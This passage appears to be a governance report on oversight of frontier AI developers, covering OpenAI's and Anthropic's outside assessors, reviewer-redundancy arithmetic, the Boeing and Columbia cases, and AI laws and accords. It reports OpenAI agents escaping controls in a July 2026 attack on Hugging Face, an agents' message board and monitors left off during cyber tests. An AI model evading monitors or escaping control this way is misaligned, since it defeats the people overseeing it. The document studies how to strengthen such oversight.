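Only METR has these rights. Anthropic has designed three tiers of assessors, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Assessors in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over publication, but a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic still chooses its assessors,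 so a group that expects more work has some reason to stay on good terms with it.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. All four study or evaluate AI models, but their tasks and terms differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it examines | Length | Access to staff | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
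| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control in training, testing or internal use | Four months | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can ask for others | The public, in two reports, after any redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced | Not announced | The public, after any redactions |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | The SSC in full; the public after redactions, for released models only |
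| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Not announced | Not announced | Mainly OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns |

Transluce has the clearest route to the directors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the SSC will receive its complete, unredacted findings. Transluce and OpenAI can take disputes over access or redactions to company executives and the SSC, and Transluce can also approach the SSC directly. The directors therefore get information that management cannot edit, although the SSC has no visible staff of its own to help it read a technical report.

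The full version matters because the public one will leave out a lot. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. The public may therefore not learn of problems in the kind of unreleased prototype behind the July attack. Transluce takes no payment for the work, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any requests for more access. Transluce will publish those requests and whether OpenAI agreed to them.

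Apollo Research is sending six people under its deal with OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential to the deal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. According to thezvi, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. An employee's warning could therefore lead Apollo to state publicly that OpenAI had declined to confirm a point, without readers learning what the point was.

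METR can set its own priorities within the training run it studies, and will have samples of the model's behaviour and the records of OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover monitoring, but had not settled its scope.

Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than oversight, since its main readers will be the researchers who train the models. thezvi compares it to contract work. The work could well make the models safer, but directors are unlikely to learn anything from it that management would prefer to keep from them.

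### Does the access match Altman's pledge?

Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Critics said the same of the programme as a whole. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

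Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors can investigate and offers each assessor different terms.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI's post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, linked the programme to the voluntary White House accord the company had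 signed in September, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

The reply defends the programme as a first step, but it does not show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. Anthropic gave METR access much closer to an employee's a month earlier, so such access was possible despite the lack of standards. OpenAI has reason to worry that assessors could carry its secrets to competitors. The new agreements also improve on the brief Hugging Face investigation, in which the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

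thezvi makes the most important criticism for governance, which is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce may come closer in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks. OpenAI would then provide information on how evaluation results affect its decisions to release models, which could show whether the SAG and the SSC received the evidence they needed.

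The pilots might still have missed the warning signs of May and June. An assessor who could read internal messages, or one any employee could approach, might have heard about the agents' message board from the team that saw it in late May. Transluce's review of alignment evaluations would probably not have uncovered it. METR will see monitoring records for one training run, but in June OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on the cyber tests. METR had also wanted to examine internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as its example.

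## When does adding another overseer make oversight weaker?

Adding another overseer weakens oversight if it makes the existing ones careless or lets the company choose whose approval to seek. If the new body relies on the same evidence as the others, it may make little difference.

Layers can also work very well, because reviewers with different information and interests catch different errors. An evaluator who has spent weeks with a model may know that a test was too easy. A director can ask why the launch can't wait, and a cloud partner may know how its customers would use the model. Someone whose bonus depends on the launch is also unlikely to excuse the same things as someone with no stake in the company. Engineers call this *redundancy*. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who has criticised its careless use, writes in a passage quoted by Institutional Investor that even unreliable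 parts can make a much more reliable system if they are independent and work in parallel.

### Three reviewers and one flawed report

Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10 percent of dangerous releases, and any one of them can stop a release. These figures are invented, since nobody has published how often a safety committee misses a dangerous model. If the reviewers' errors are independent, all three miss 0.1 percent of dangerous releases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

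Now suppose that 30 percent of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, such as a capabilities report that overlooks a danger. That report misleads all three at once in 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percent, of cases. Each reviewer's other misses, at 0.7 × 0.1 or 7 percent, remain independent. The joint rate is therefore

0.3 × 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.1)³ ≈ 0.03,

or about 3 percent, which is thirty times the rate for fully independent reviewers. Nearly all of it comes from the report. A fourth reviewer who reads the same report would reduce the rate only from 3.03 to 3.00 percent, whereas halving the share of misses that the report causes would reduce it to about 1.6 percent.

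| Arrangement | Dangerous releases missed |
|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 10% |
| Three independent reviewers, any of whom can stop a release | 0.1% |
| Three reviewers with a shared cause behind 30% of their misses, any of whom can stop a release | 3.03% |
| Four reviewers on the same terms | 3.00% |
| Three independent reviewers, two of whom must object | 2.8% |
| Three independent reviewers, all of whom must object | 27.1% |
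| Three independent but careless reviewers who each miss half, any of whom can stop a release | 12.5% |

The rule for stopping a release matters as much as the number of reviewers. If three reviewers must all object to stop a release, a mistake by any one of them lets a dangerous model through, and the group does much worse than a single reviewer who can stop it alone. An adviser whose warnings the chief executive always rejects does not reduce the chance that a dangerous model is released.

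Giving every reviewer the power to stop a release also delays more safe releases. If each of three reviewers wrongly objects to 10 percent of safe releases, and their mistakes are independent, together they will hold up about 27 percent. A company delayed that often has a strong reason to look for ways around its reviewers.

Reviewers may also become less careful because they know that others will check the same model. If one careful reviewer misses 10 percent of dangers, three independent reviewers do worse only when each misses more than about 46 percent, because 0.46 cubed is roughly 0.1. With two reviewers, the threshold is about 32 percent. Reviewers would have to become very careless to reach either figure, so a little complacency does not cancel the benefit of a second opinion.

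### Sagan's three mechanisms

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US authorities hurried to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warns that extra guards could increase the risk they were supposed to reduce, and describes three ways this could happen.

A *common-cause failure*, which Sagan calls a common-mode error, is one fault that defeats several safeguards at once, as the flawed report does in the example. Sagan's guards illustrate a worse kind, in which the extra safeguard causes the fault. Each additional guard knows how the other guards work and might secretly help the attackers. Similarly, each new overseer of an AI developer needs access to confidential models and test results, which creates another opportunity for a leak or a break-in.

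*Shirking* happens when people do less work because they expect someone else to do it. A diligent director with an hour to read a safety report may reasonably skip the part the advisory group already checked, while the advisory group assumes the directors will ask the hard questions. At least two OpenAI teams saw warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. Each may have expected someone else to raise the alarm, but no public evidence shows that this is why work continued.

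Sagan's third mechanism is *overcompensation*, in which an organisation takes greater risks because it feels better protected. A developer might test a more dangerous model because it trusts its monitoring, its sealed test environment and its review committees. Even if these protections work, the added danger cancels out their benefit. If they are weaker than the developer thought, it is worse off than before it added them.

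The size of these effects matters, but Sagan's article does not establish it. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) reworks Sagan's numerical illustration of shirking. In its example, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards provide more security than one, but with six guards, security falls to zero because each guard is completely ineffective.

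Bunn changed one assumption, so that each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. Total effectiveness then peaks well above Sagan's maximum and declines slowly, without collapsing. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to almost 100 percent and stays there for any guard force of ordinary size. Bunn finds the multiplied version more plausible because many sites employ large numbers of guards, and their managers evidently do not think the guards are useless. Nobody had public data to show which curve was right. Nobody has such data for AI safety committees either, so a claim that a developer has too many of them is currently a guess about how adding committees changes their total effectiveness.

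In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-cause failure. A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how strong it is in a real company.

Bunn adds a practical danger that Sagan does not mention. An organisation that recruits guards in a hurry may lower its standards, cut training or make the existing guards work longer hours. Interviews with guards suggested that all three had happened at some US nuclear plants after 2001. AI developers could easily repeat this mistake, because few people can judge a technical safety case. A developer that creates three committees may have the same few experts sitting on all three, with less time to read before each meeting.

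### Many hands

Adding an overseer can also weaken oversight by making it harder to hold anyone responsible afterwards. Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

Thompson thinks that two common responses distort the idea of responsibility. One is to blame the person at the top of the hierarchy, who may have had no way of knowing what went wrong. The other is to blame the whole group, which treats a member who objected the same as one who ignored the evidence. Thompson prefers to judge each person separately, and to hold them responsible if their act or omission helped cause the outcome and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. Thompson returned to the problem in complex organisations in *Designing Responsibility* (2017).

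Layered oversight gives people an excuse under each of these tests. Suppose an advisory group approves a flawed report, a board committee relies on it and the chief executive releases the model. The advisory group can point out it did not make the decision, the chief executive can plead ignorance of the flaw, and the committee can say it reasonably trusted both. None of these excuses is absurd, but ignorance should count for much less when it was someone's job to find out.

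Responsibility often still exists but is divided among several people. One person may be responsible for a poor test, another for failing to question it and a third for ignoring a late warning. An investigator with good records can still hold each of them accountable. Without records, it is hard to tell who was responsible for what, and people who don't expect to answer for their part have less reason to take care next time. Nobody is known to have faced a penalty for the India test, for example.

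### Whose approval, and which reviewer?

Having several reviewing bodies can also weaken oversight by creating disputes over whose approval a decision needs. Employees know where to take a dangerous model when there is a single overseer. With three, they may disagree about whether an update counts as a new release, whether a test inside the company counts as deployment, or whether one body's approval makes another review unnecessary. The work usually continues while they argue, because only the team that wants to launch has a deadline.

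Adding an overseer can also weaken oversight by letting a company choose the more lenient reviewer. Suppose that a strict committee misses 10 percent of dangerous releases and a new one misses 30 percent. If both must approve a release, and their errors are independent, only 3 percent of dangerous releases get through. If either can approve a release, the company will tend to go to the new committee, and the miss rate rises to 30 percent, three times what it was with the strict committee alone.

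A manager can choose a sympathetic overseer without appearing to, by describing a change as minor or by presenting a safety question as a legal or commercial one. In 2007 the US mortgage lender Countrywide changed its charter and moved from one federal banking regulator to another that had a reputation for being less strict. No public evidence shows that a frontier developer has deliberately steered decisions to whichever of its safety bodies was most likely to agree.

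### Boeing before the crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety, and the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the central claim to go ahead in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021).

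There had been no trial, so the judge, Morgan Zurn, had to accept the stockholders' specific allegations, many of which came from Boeing's own board records. According to those allegations, no board committee was directly responsible for aeroplane safety, and the audit committee concentrated on financial risks. The directors did not discuss safety regularly, and no procedure required managers to report safety problems to them. After the first crash, the directors accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe.

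Boeing before 2019 is therefore a poor example of too many overseers. Lower-level employees were reviewing safety, but the board hardly was, and no reliable channel connected the two. The main lesson from this period is that a board can meet often and contribute almost nothing on the subject that matters most.

The aircraft had another overseer, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies civil aircraft in the United States, but its staff relied partly on what Boeing told them. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million to resolve a fraud conspiracy charge over the FAA's evaluation of the 737 MAX. This fits the calculation, because a second reviewer adds little protection against an error or a lie in information that both reviewers get from the same company.

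### Boeing after it added layers

The stockholders settled in November 2021. Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to create a board committee for aerospace safety and a safety organisation that reported to the committee and the chief engineer. At least three directors had to have relevant experience. According to *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), the board then discussed safety at every meeting, and the committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024.

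On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a new 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries. A supplier had delivered the aircraft's body with faulty rivets, and Boeing workers had removed four bolts to open the plug for repairs. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs. The workers closed the plug without putting the bolts back, made no record of removing them and did not carry out a quality inspection before the aircraft went to the airline.

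The new committee responded within a day and soon inspected the factory, a much better response than the old board's after the first crash. But it had not prevented the accident. The failure occurred on the factory floor, where one inspection would probably have caught it, and the extra reporting to directors did not replace that inspection.

The directors had received reports on a related problem, in which workers certified steps they had not completed properly. Managers described new training and better tools, but by 2023 they had to tell the directors that these efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". A director could read this as a sign that management was working on the problem or that its methods had failed. Zurn, who also heard the second lawsuit, read it the first way, as an ongoing risk that did not require the board to intervene.

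Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. Directors are liable for poor oversight only if they act in bad faith, and the stockholders had treated almost every safety report as a warning that the board had ignored. She accepted Boeing's reply that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". That is sensible as law, since punishing directors for asking for information would encourage them to ask for less. But the ruling doesn't show that the board oversaw safety well, because a board can act in good faith and still miss what matters in a thick pile of reports.

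Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, recommend that other companies adopt clear committee mandates, channels for passing problems upwards and written records of how those problems were handled, partly because these help to defend directors in court. This advice is unsurprising from a firm that represented Boeing, and most of it would also improve safety. Still, a company could build an oversight system that protects its directors from lawsuits without making its products much safer.

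### Columbia and NASA's safety staff

A piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during its launch on 16 January 2003. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. NASA had safety staff at its headquarters, at its regional centres and in the shuttle programme, and its contractors had their own.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that NASA's safety organisation lacked independence, resources and authority. The shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it. NASA had created a headquarters safety office after it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986, but that office had no direct authority over the programme's safety staff.

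Safety representatives attended the meetings where managers discussed the foam, but the investigators described them as passive. Telling them to try harder would not have helped much. According to the investigators, safety staff usually had to choose between accepting the engineers' analysis and arguing with people who knew more and had better tools.

Columbia is also an example of a common-cause failure. Engineers estimated the damage with a computer model designed for far smaller pieces of debris. It predicted deep damage, but they discounted the result because the model normally overestimated. Everyone above them relied on their conclusion that the shuttle could return safely. Several groups discussed the danger, but none had a separate estimate.

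A better estimate needed photographs of the wing, which military equipment might have provided, but NASA's organizational layers made them harder to get. Engineers sent one request through their own department instead of the mission's chain of command, and shuttle managers took this to mean that the images would be useful rather than essential. Managers looked for someone with a formal requirement for the images, found nobody and withdrew a request that had already reached the Defense Department. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger before they could get the images that might have proved it.

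The case provides less support for overcompensation. Foam had come off on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. Their complacency came more from past success than from trust in the safety organisation. There is also no evidence in this case that managers chose a lenient reviewer.

The investigators thought the problem was that NASA's safety bodies depended on the programme they were checking. Rather than fewer overseers, they recommended an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's engineering requirements, and a headquarters safety office with its own budget and direct authority over the programme's safety staff.

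### Where the comparison with AI fails

Errors are harder to keep independent in AI oversight than in a factory, where a defect such as a missing bolt does not try to get past an inspector. OpenAI's agents did get past controls in July 2026, and a capable model might find one method that defeats several safeguards at once. Sagan's nuclear guards are a closer comparison in this respect, since they face people who look for weaknesses. Bunn likewise distinguishes between protecting a system from accidents and protecting it from an intelligent attacker, who may think of something its designers did not.

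Aviation also has much clearer standards than AI safety. An inspector can check whether four bolts are in place, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Two honest reviewers can read the same evidence and disagree, so disagreement is weaker evidence of a mistake than it would be in aviation.

AI developers can check an estimate more easily than NASA could, because a second team can run a model thousands of times with its own tests, while NASA could not fly the same mission again. A developer could also measure how well its reviewers work by planting a known flaw in a report and counting who finds it. Boeing did something similar on the factory floor by deliberately leaving objects in aircraft for inspectors to find. If all three of a developer's oversight bodies missed the same planted flaw, the developer would learn that they were less independent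 than they seemed.

### Is a single overseer easier to capture?

Defenders of layers reasonably reply that a single body is easier to win over or get rid of. A chief executive who appoints the only safety group can choose agreeable members, decline to reappoint awkward ones or dissolve the group during a reorganisation. Doing the same to a board committee and an outside assessor as well would be much harder. At OpenAI, for example, the chief executive cannot single-handedly remove the directors on the Safety and Security Committee. Zico Kolter testified that this committee twice asked for a delay, which suggests that a second body can add something, though nobody outside the company knows whether the Safety Advisory Group had raised the same concerns.

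More overseers may also make each one braver. Bunn cites interviews in which some guards said they would probably run from a serious attack because they expected to lose. He reasons that guards with enough colleagues would be more likely to stay and fight. A lone safety officer who expects to lose an argument with the chief executive has a similar reason to keep quiet, and might speak up if a director were likely to agree. A larger group can also require two people to approve any critical step, so one dishonest or careless member can do less harm.

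This reply depends on independence as much as the reviewer calculation does. If three bodies each have an independent 20 percent chance of coming under management's influence, all three will do so less than 1 percent of the time. If the same person appoints all of them, the figure may be close to 20 percent, however many bodies there are. The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company share most of their directors, so they should not count as two separate protections against capture.

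Adding an overseer is therefore likely to help when it gets evidence unfiltered by the other overseers, when the people who control its seats and budget don't also control the others', and when it can stop a release or force someone with that power to answer its objections. Everyone also has to know which decisions need its consent, and its approval must not replace a stricter reviewer's.

A single body is better when several would read the same report, when there are too few experts to staff more than one, or when a decision is needed within minutes, as in a security emergency. That body would need the power to stop the work, a named person to answer for its decisions, and some protection from the managers it might displease. Without that protection, the risk of capture probably justifies a second overseer, even if it adds little new information.

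OpenAI meets some of the conditions for layered oversight. Different people appoint its advisory group and its board committee, but most of the evidence the two bodies receive comes from the same company staff, apart from Transluce's direct reports to the committee.

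## What do laws and agreements require of internal oversight?

Frontier developers can mostly design their own safety oversight, and no US or EU law appears to require a committee's consent before they release a model. OpenAI's restructuring agreements give its board committee an approval right, but they bind only OpenAI. California requires large developers to publish safety rules and follow them. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to separate the people who monitor a risk from the people whose work creates it. The White House Accord of September 2026, which nobody can enforce, calls for an outside auditor and an independent board committee.

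### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

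The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. One is "instituting internal governance practices" to ensure the company carries out the rest. Another is reviewing risk assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. Neither item requires a safety committee, an independent reviewer or a named official. A company whose chief executive decided everything alone could comply by publishing a description of that arrangement.

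Because a developer must follow whatever it publishes, it has a reason to promise little. This may help explain why OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its official framework under SB 53, gives the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) a smaller role than the older Preparedness Framework does. A developer can later weaken its framework without permission, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

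The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue, so the fine matters less than the publicity unless the state can count many separate violations.

The state may also struggle to detect violations. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The state's complaint that OpenAI did not fully answer its subpoenas supports this criticism.

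Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but the definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either from the attack on Hugging Face. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents might fit this category, since the company was testing their hacking ability and did not intend them to escape, but a company lawyer could reasonably argue that they do not.

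### Whom can an employee tell?

SB 53's rules on staff reports do more for internal oversight. A large developer must let certain employees anonymously report a serious danger or a breach of the law. It must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

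This gives directors some news that managers might otherwise have kept to themselves. But a quarter is a long time to wait in a security emergency. If someone at OpenAI had used such a channel in late May 2026 to report the agents' message board, the company could have waited until August, after the July attack, to tell the directors and still met the deadline.

It is also unclear which directors at OpenAI should receive the reports. The law refers to the developer's directors, but the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation's board. OpenAI assigns responsibility for SB 53 to another entity, OpenAI OpCo LLC, and a limited liability company is not required to have directors. If the reports went to the board of OpenAI Group, the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, would probably still see them, because the restructuring agreements entitle him to the information that the Group's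 directors receive.

The law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version also covered contractors, but legislators removed them. Protected employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them or a colleague who can investigate the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public.

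Outside evaluators such as METR are not on that list. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two of the safety employees OpenAI dismissed in October, therefore might not be able to rely on SB 53 to protect their conversations with outside safety organisations, even if those conversations were part of their jobs. A warning to their managers would be a stronger basis for a claim. If an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard gives companies good reason to keep a written record of their grounds for dismissal.

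### New York, Illinois and California's 2026 laws

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It also relies on published frameworks, so its effect on a developer's committees should be similar. The biggest difference for internal oversight is probably its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Meeting it requires a clear route from the engineer who sees the problem to the person who decides whether to report it, whereas a company could meet SB 53's 15-day deadline even if a report went unread for a week. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

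Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. These audits could fill the gap that ARI identified in California, since auditors would check a developer's conduct without waiting for a leak. As with internal audits, how useful they are to directors will depend on whether the auditors test how well the procedures work or only check the paperwork.

California's two 2026 laws deal more with outside reviewers than with a developer's own committees. SB 813 began as a proposal for the state to recognise private organisations that would verify AI companies' safety practices, and AB 1405 as a proposal to register AI auditors and limit their conflicts of interest. Both are likely to affect internal oversight indirectly, by making it easier for board committees that seek a credible second opinion to find one.

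### The four roles in the EU's Code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including large-scale threats to public health and safety. The European Commission describes the Code of Practice as a voluntary tool for showing compliance. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign the Code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance another way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

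The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is much more specific about internal oversight than SB 53. In Commitment 8, signatories promise to define "clear responsibilities" for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. The chapter separates four roles.

| Role | Task | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervises how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, or an independent council or board |
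| Ownership | Manages the risk and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | Helps the owners, checks their work and conducts risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or product development |
| Assurance | Advises the overseers on whether the company's processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

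Suppose a developer's new model is good at hacking. The head of research *owns* the risk, because that person can change or stop the training. A chief risk officer, who has no product to launch, *monitors* the risk and assesses how dangerous the model is. Internal auditors give *assurance* by checking whether both are doing what the company promised, and they report to the board committee that exercises *oversight*. With this division of roles, the head of research cannot later claim that safety was the risk officer's job, and the committee hears about the risk from someone other than the people training the model.

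The Code calls for an independent monitor, which some developers have lacked. Jared Kaplan was both Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief science officer, so he would probably have counted as an owner of the risk. Anthropic would then have needed another executive to monitor it. OpenAI's SAG does some of the monitoring, but its members are unnamed, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them is independent of research and product work.

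Signatories that copy this arrangement exactly are presumed to have met the commitment under the Code, but they can instead argue that a different structure suits their company. Smaller companies may give oversight to a single director.

Under the Code, the board should also oversee whether people in these roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is relevant to the SSC, which has no visible staff of its own. The chapter's examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which employees say they feel comfortable raising concerns. An anonymous survey would have been useful at OpenAI in October, after Korbak and his colleagues wrote that employees had become afraid to discuss safety.

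Breaking the AI Act could cost a developer far more than breaking SB 53. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, 3 percent would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. But a signatory that left the monitoring role empty would not automatically be fined, because the fines are for breaching the Act and the Code is only one way to comply with it.

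### OpenAI's board in Ireland

The EU rules have added another board to OpenAI's oversight. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of the company's most capable models in the EU, and its directors "exercise systemic risk oversight" under the Frontier Governance Framework. When OpenAI materially changes the framework, it must present the change to both the Irish board and the SSC "for oversight".

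The framework does not name the Irish directors or describe what information they receive about a model. It also does not name the people who own, monitor or give assurance on systemic risk. The public document only summarizes what OpenAI prepares for EU purposes, so a fuller version may fill these gaps. It would need to, because a company cannot show that responsibilities are clear by identifying only its most senior people.

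OpenAI has published no procedure for a disagreement between the Irish board and the SSC. The Irish directors could do very little if the SSC halted a model they wanted to offer, because their company depends on the American business to supply it.

The harder case is if the SSC allows a release and the Irish board objects. As directors of the legal provider, the board's members could in principle refuse to put the model on the EU market. They would have good reason to refuse if they thought the release would break the AI Act, because they owe duties to the Irish company, which could be fined. OpenAI could still release the model in the rest of the world, so a refusal would protect Europeans from some misuse of the model, but not from an attack launched with it from outside the EU.

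Even that refusal might not last, because a parent company can ordinarily replace a subsidiary's directors by a shareholder vote, and OpenAI could appoint people who agreed with the SSC. The Irish board's best protection is the regulator. Under the Code, a developer must normally give the EU's AI Office an unredacted report on a model by the time it goes on sale. If the directors also sent the office their objections, it could ask questions or evaluate the model itself. The Act also lets the Commission restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market.

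None of this would help much with a model that OpenAI uses only for research in the United States, such as the prototype behind most of the July attack, because there would be no European launch for the Irish board to refuse. The framework covers some internal use where a model might get around human oversight, so the directors could ask about such tests, but they have no obvious way to stop one.

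The Irish board could still improve oversight if its members received evidence directly from evaluators, or if they understood EU law better than the SSC does. If they only receive the same briefing a few days later, OpenAI meets a legal requirement but doesn't get a second judgement about the danger.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page. Microsoft was not among the six companies.

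According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories committed to four layers of control. First, they would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team would check that these controls work and fix any problems. Third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" would assess the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee would receive the internal and external reports and ensure that the company dealt with the findings.

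This design covers training as well as release, so it would apply to tests like OpenAI's in July. It also sends the outside auditor's report to directors, which few developers had promised before. The committee's role is to oversee the controls and see that managers correct problems, but the quoted terms do not give it a right to approve or delay a model. A developer could therefore fulfil the accord with a much weaker committee than the SSC.

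The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree what the auditor will test, although the signatories promised to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

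A voluntary promise can still gain some legal force. If a signatory copied the accord's terms into its framework under SB 53, California could penalise it for breaking them. The US Federal Trade Commission is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that publicly claimed to have controls it lacked would risk the same accusation. The accord also leaves open the possibility that its steps could become law.

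The signatories agreed on some dates when they met administration officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

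The order is a little odd, since the auditors are due a month before the standards they might use to judge a company. The board's part is also the weakest of these commitments, because it is worded as "will aim to." OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors are probably too narrow to count as an audit of the company's controls as a whole.

### Can directors be liable for not knowing?

Delaware law gives boards another reason to create reporting channels. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, stockholders sued the directors of a health care company that had paid about $250 million after employees broke the law on payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate system for reporting such problems to them. He approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing, because the evidence against them was weak.

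The duty became more demanding in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people died after the ice cream maker Blue Bell sold products contaminated with listeria. Stockholders alleged that managers had received warnings for years, but that the board had no food safety committee and no rule that such warnings should reach it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream. Directors therefore had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it, and general reports on the company's operations were not enough.

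The same reasoning would fit OpenAI or Anthropic fairly well, since each depends on AI models and acknowledges that they could cause catastrophes. It would be harder to apply to Alphabet or Microsoft, where frontier AI is one business among many. No Delaware court appears to have ruled on whether this reasoning applies to a frontier developer.

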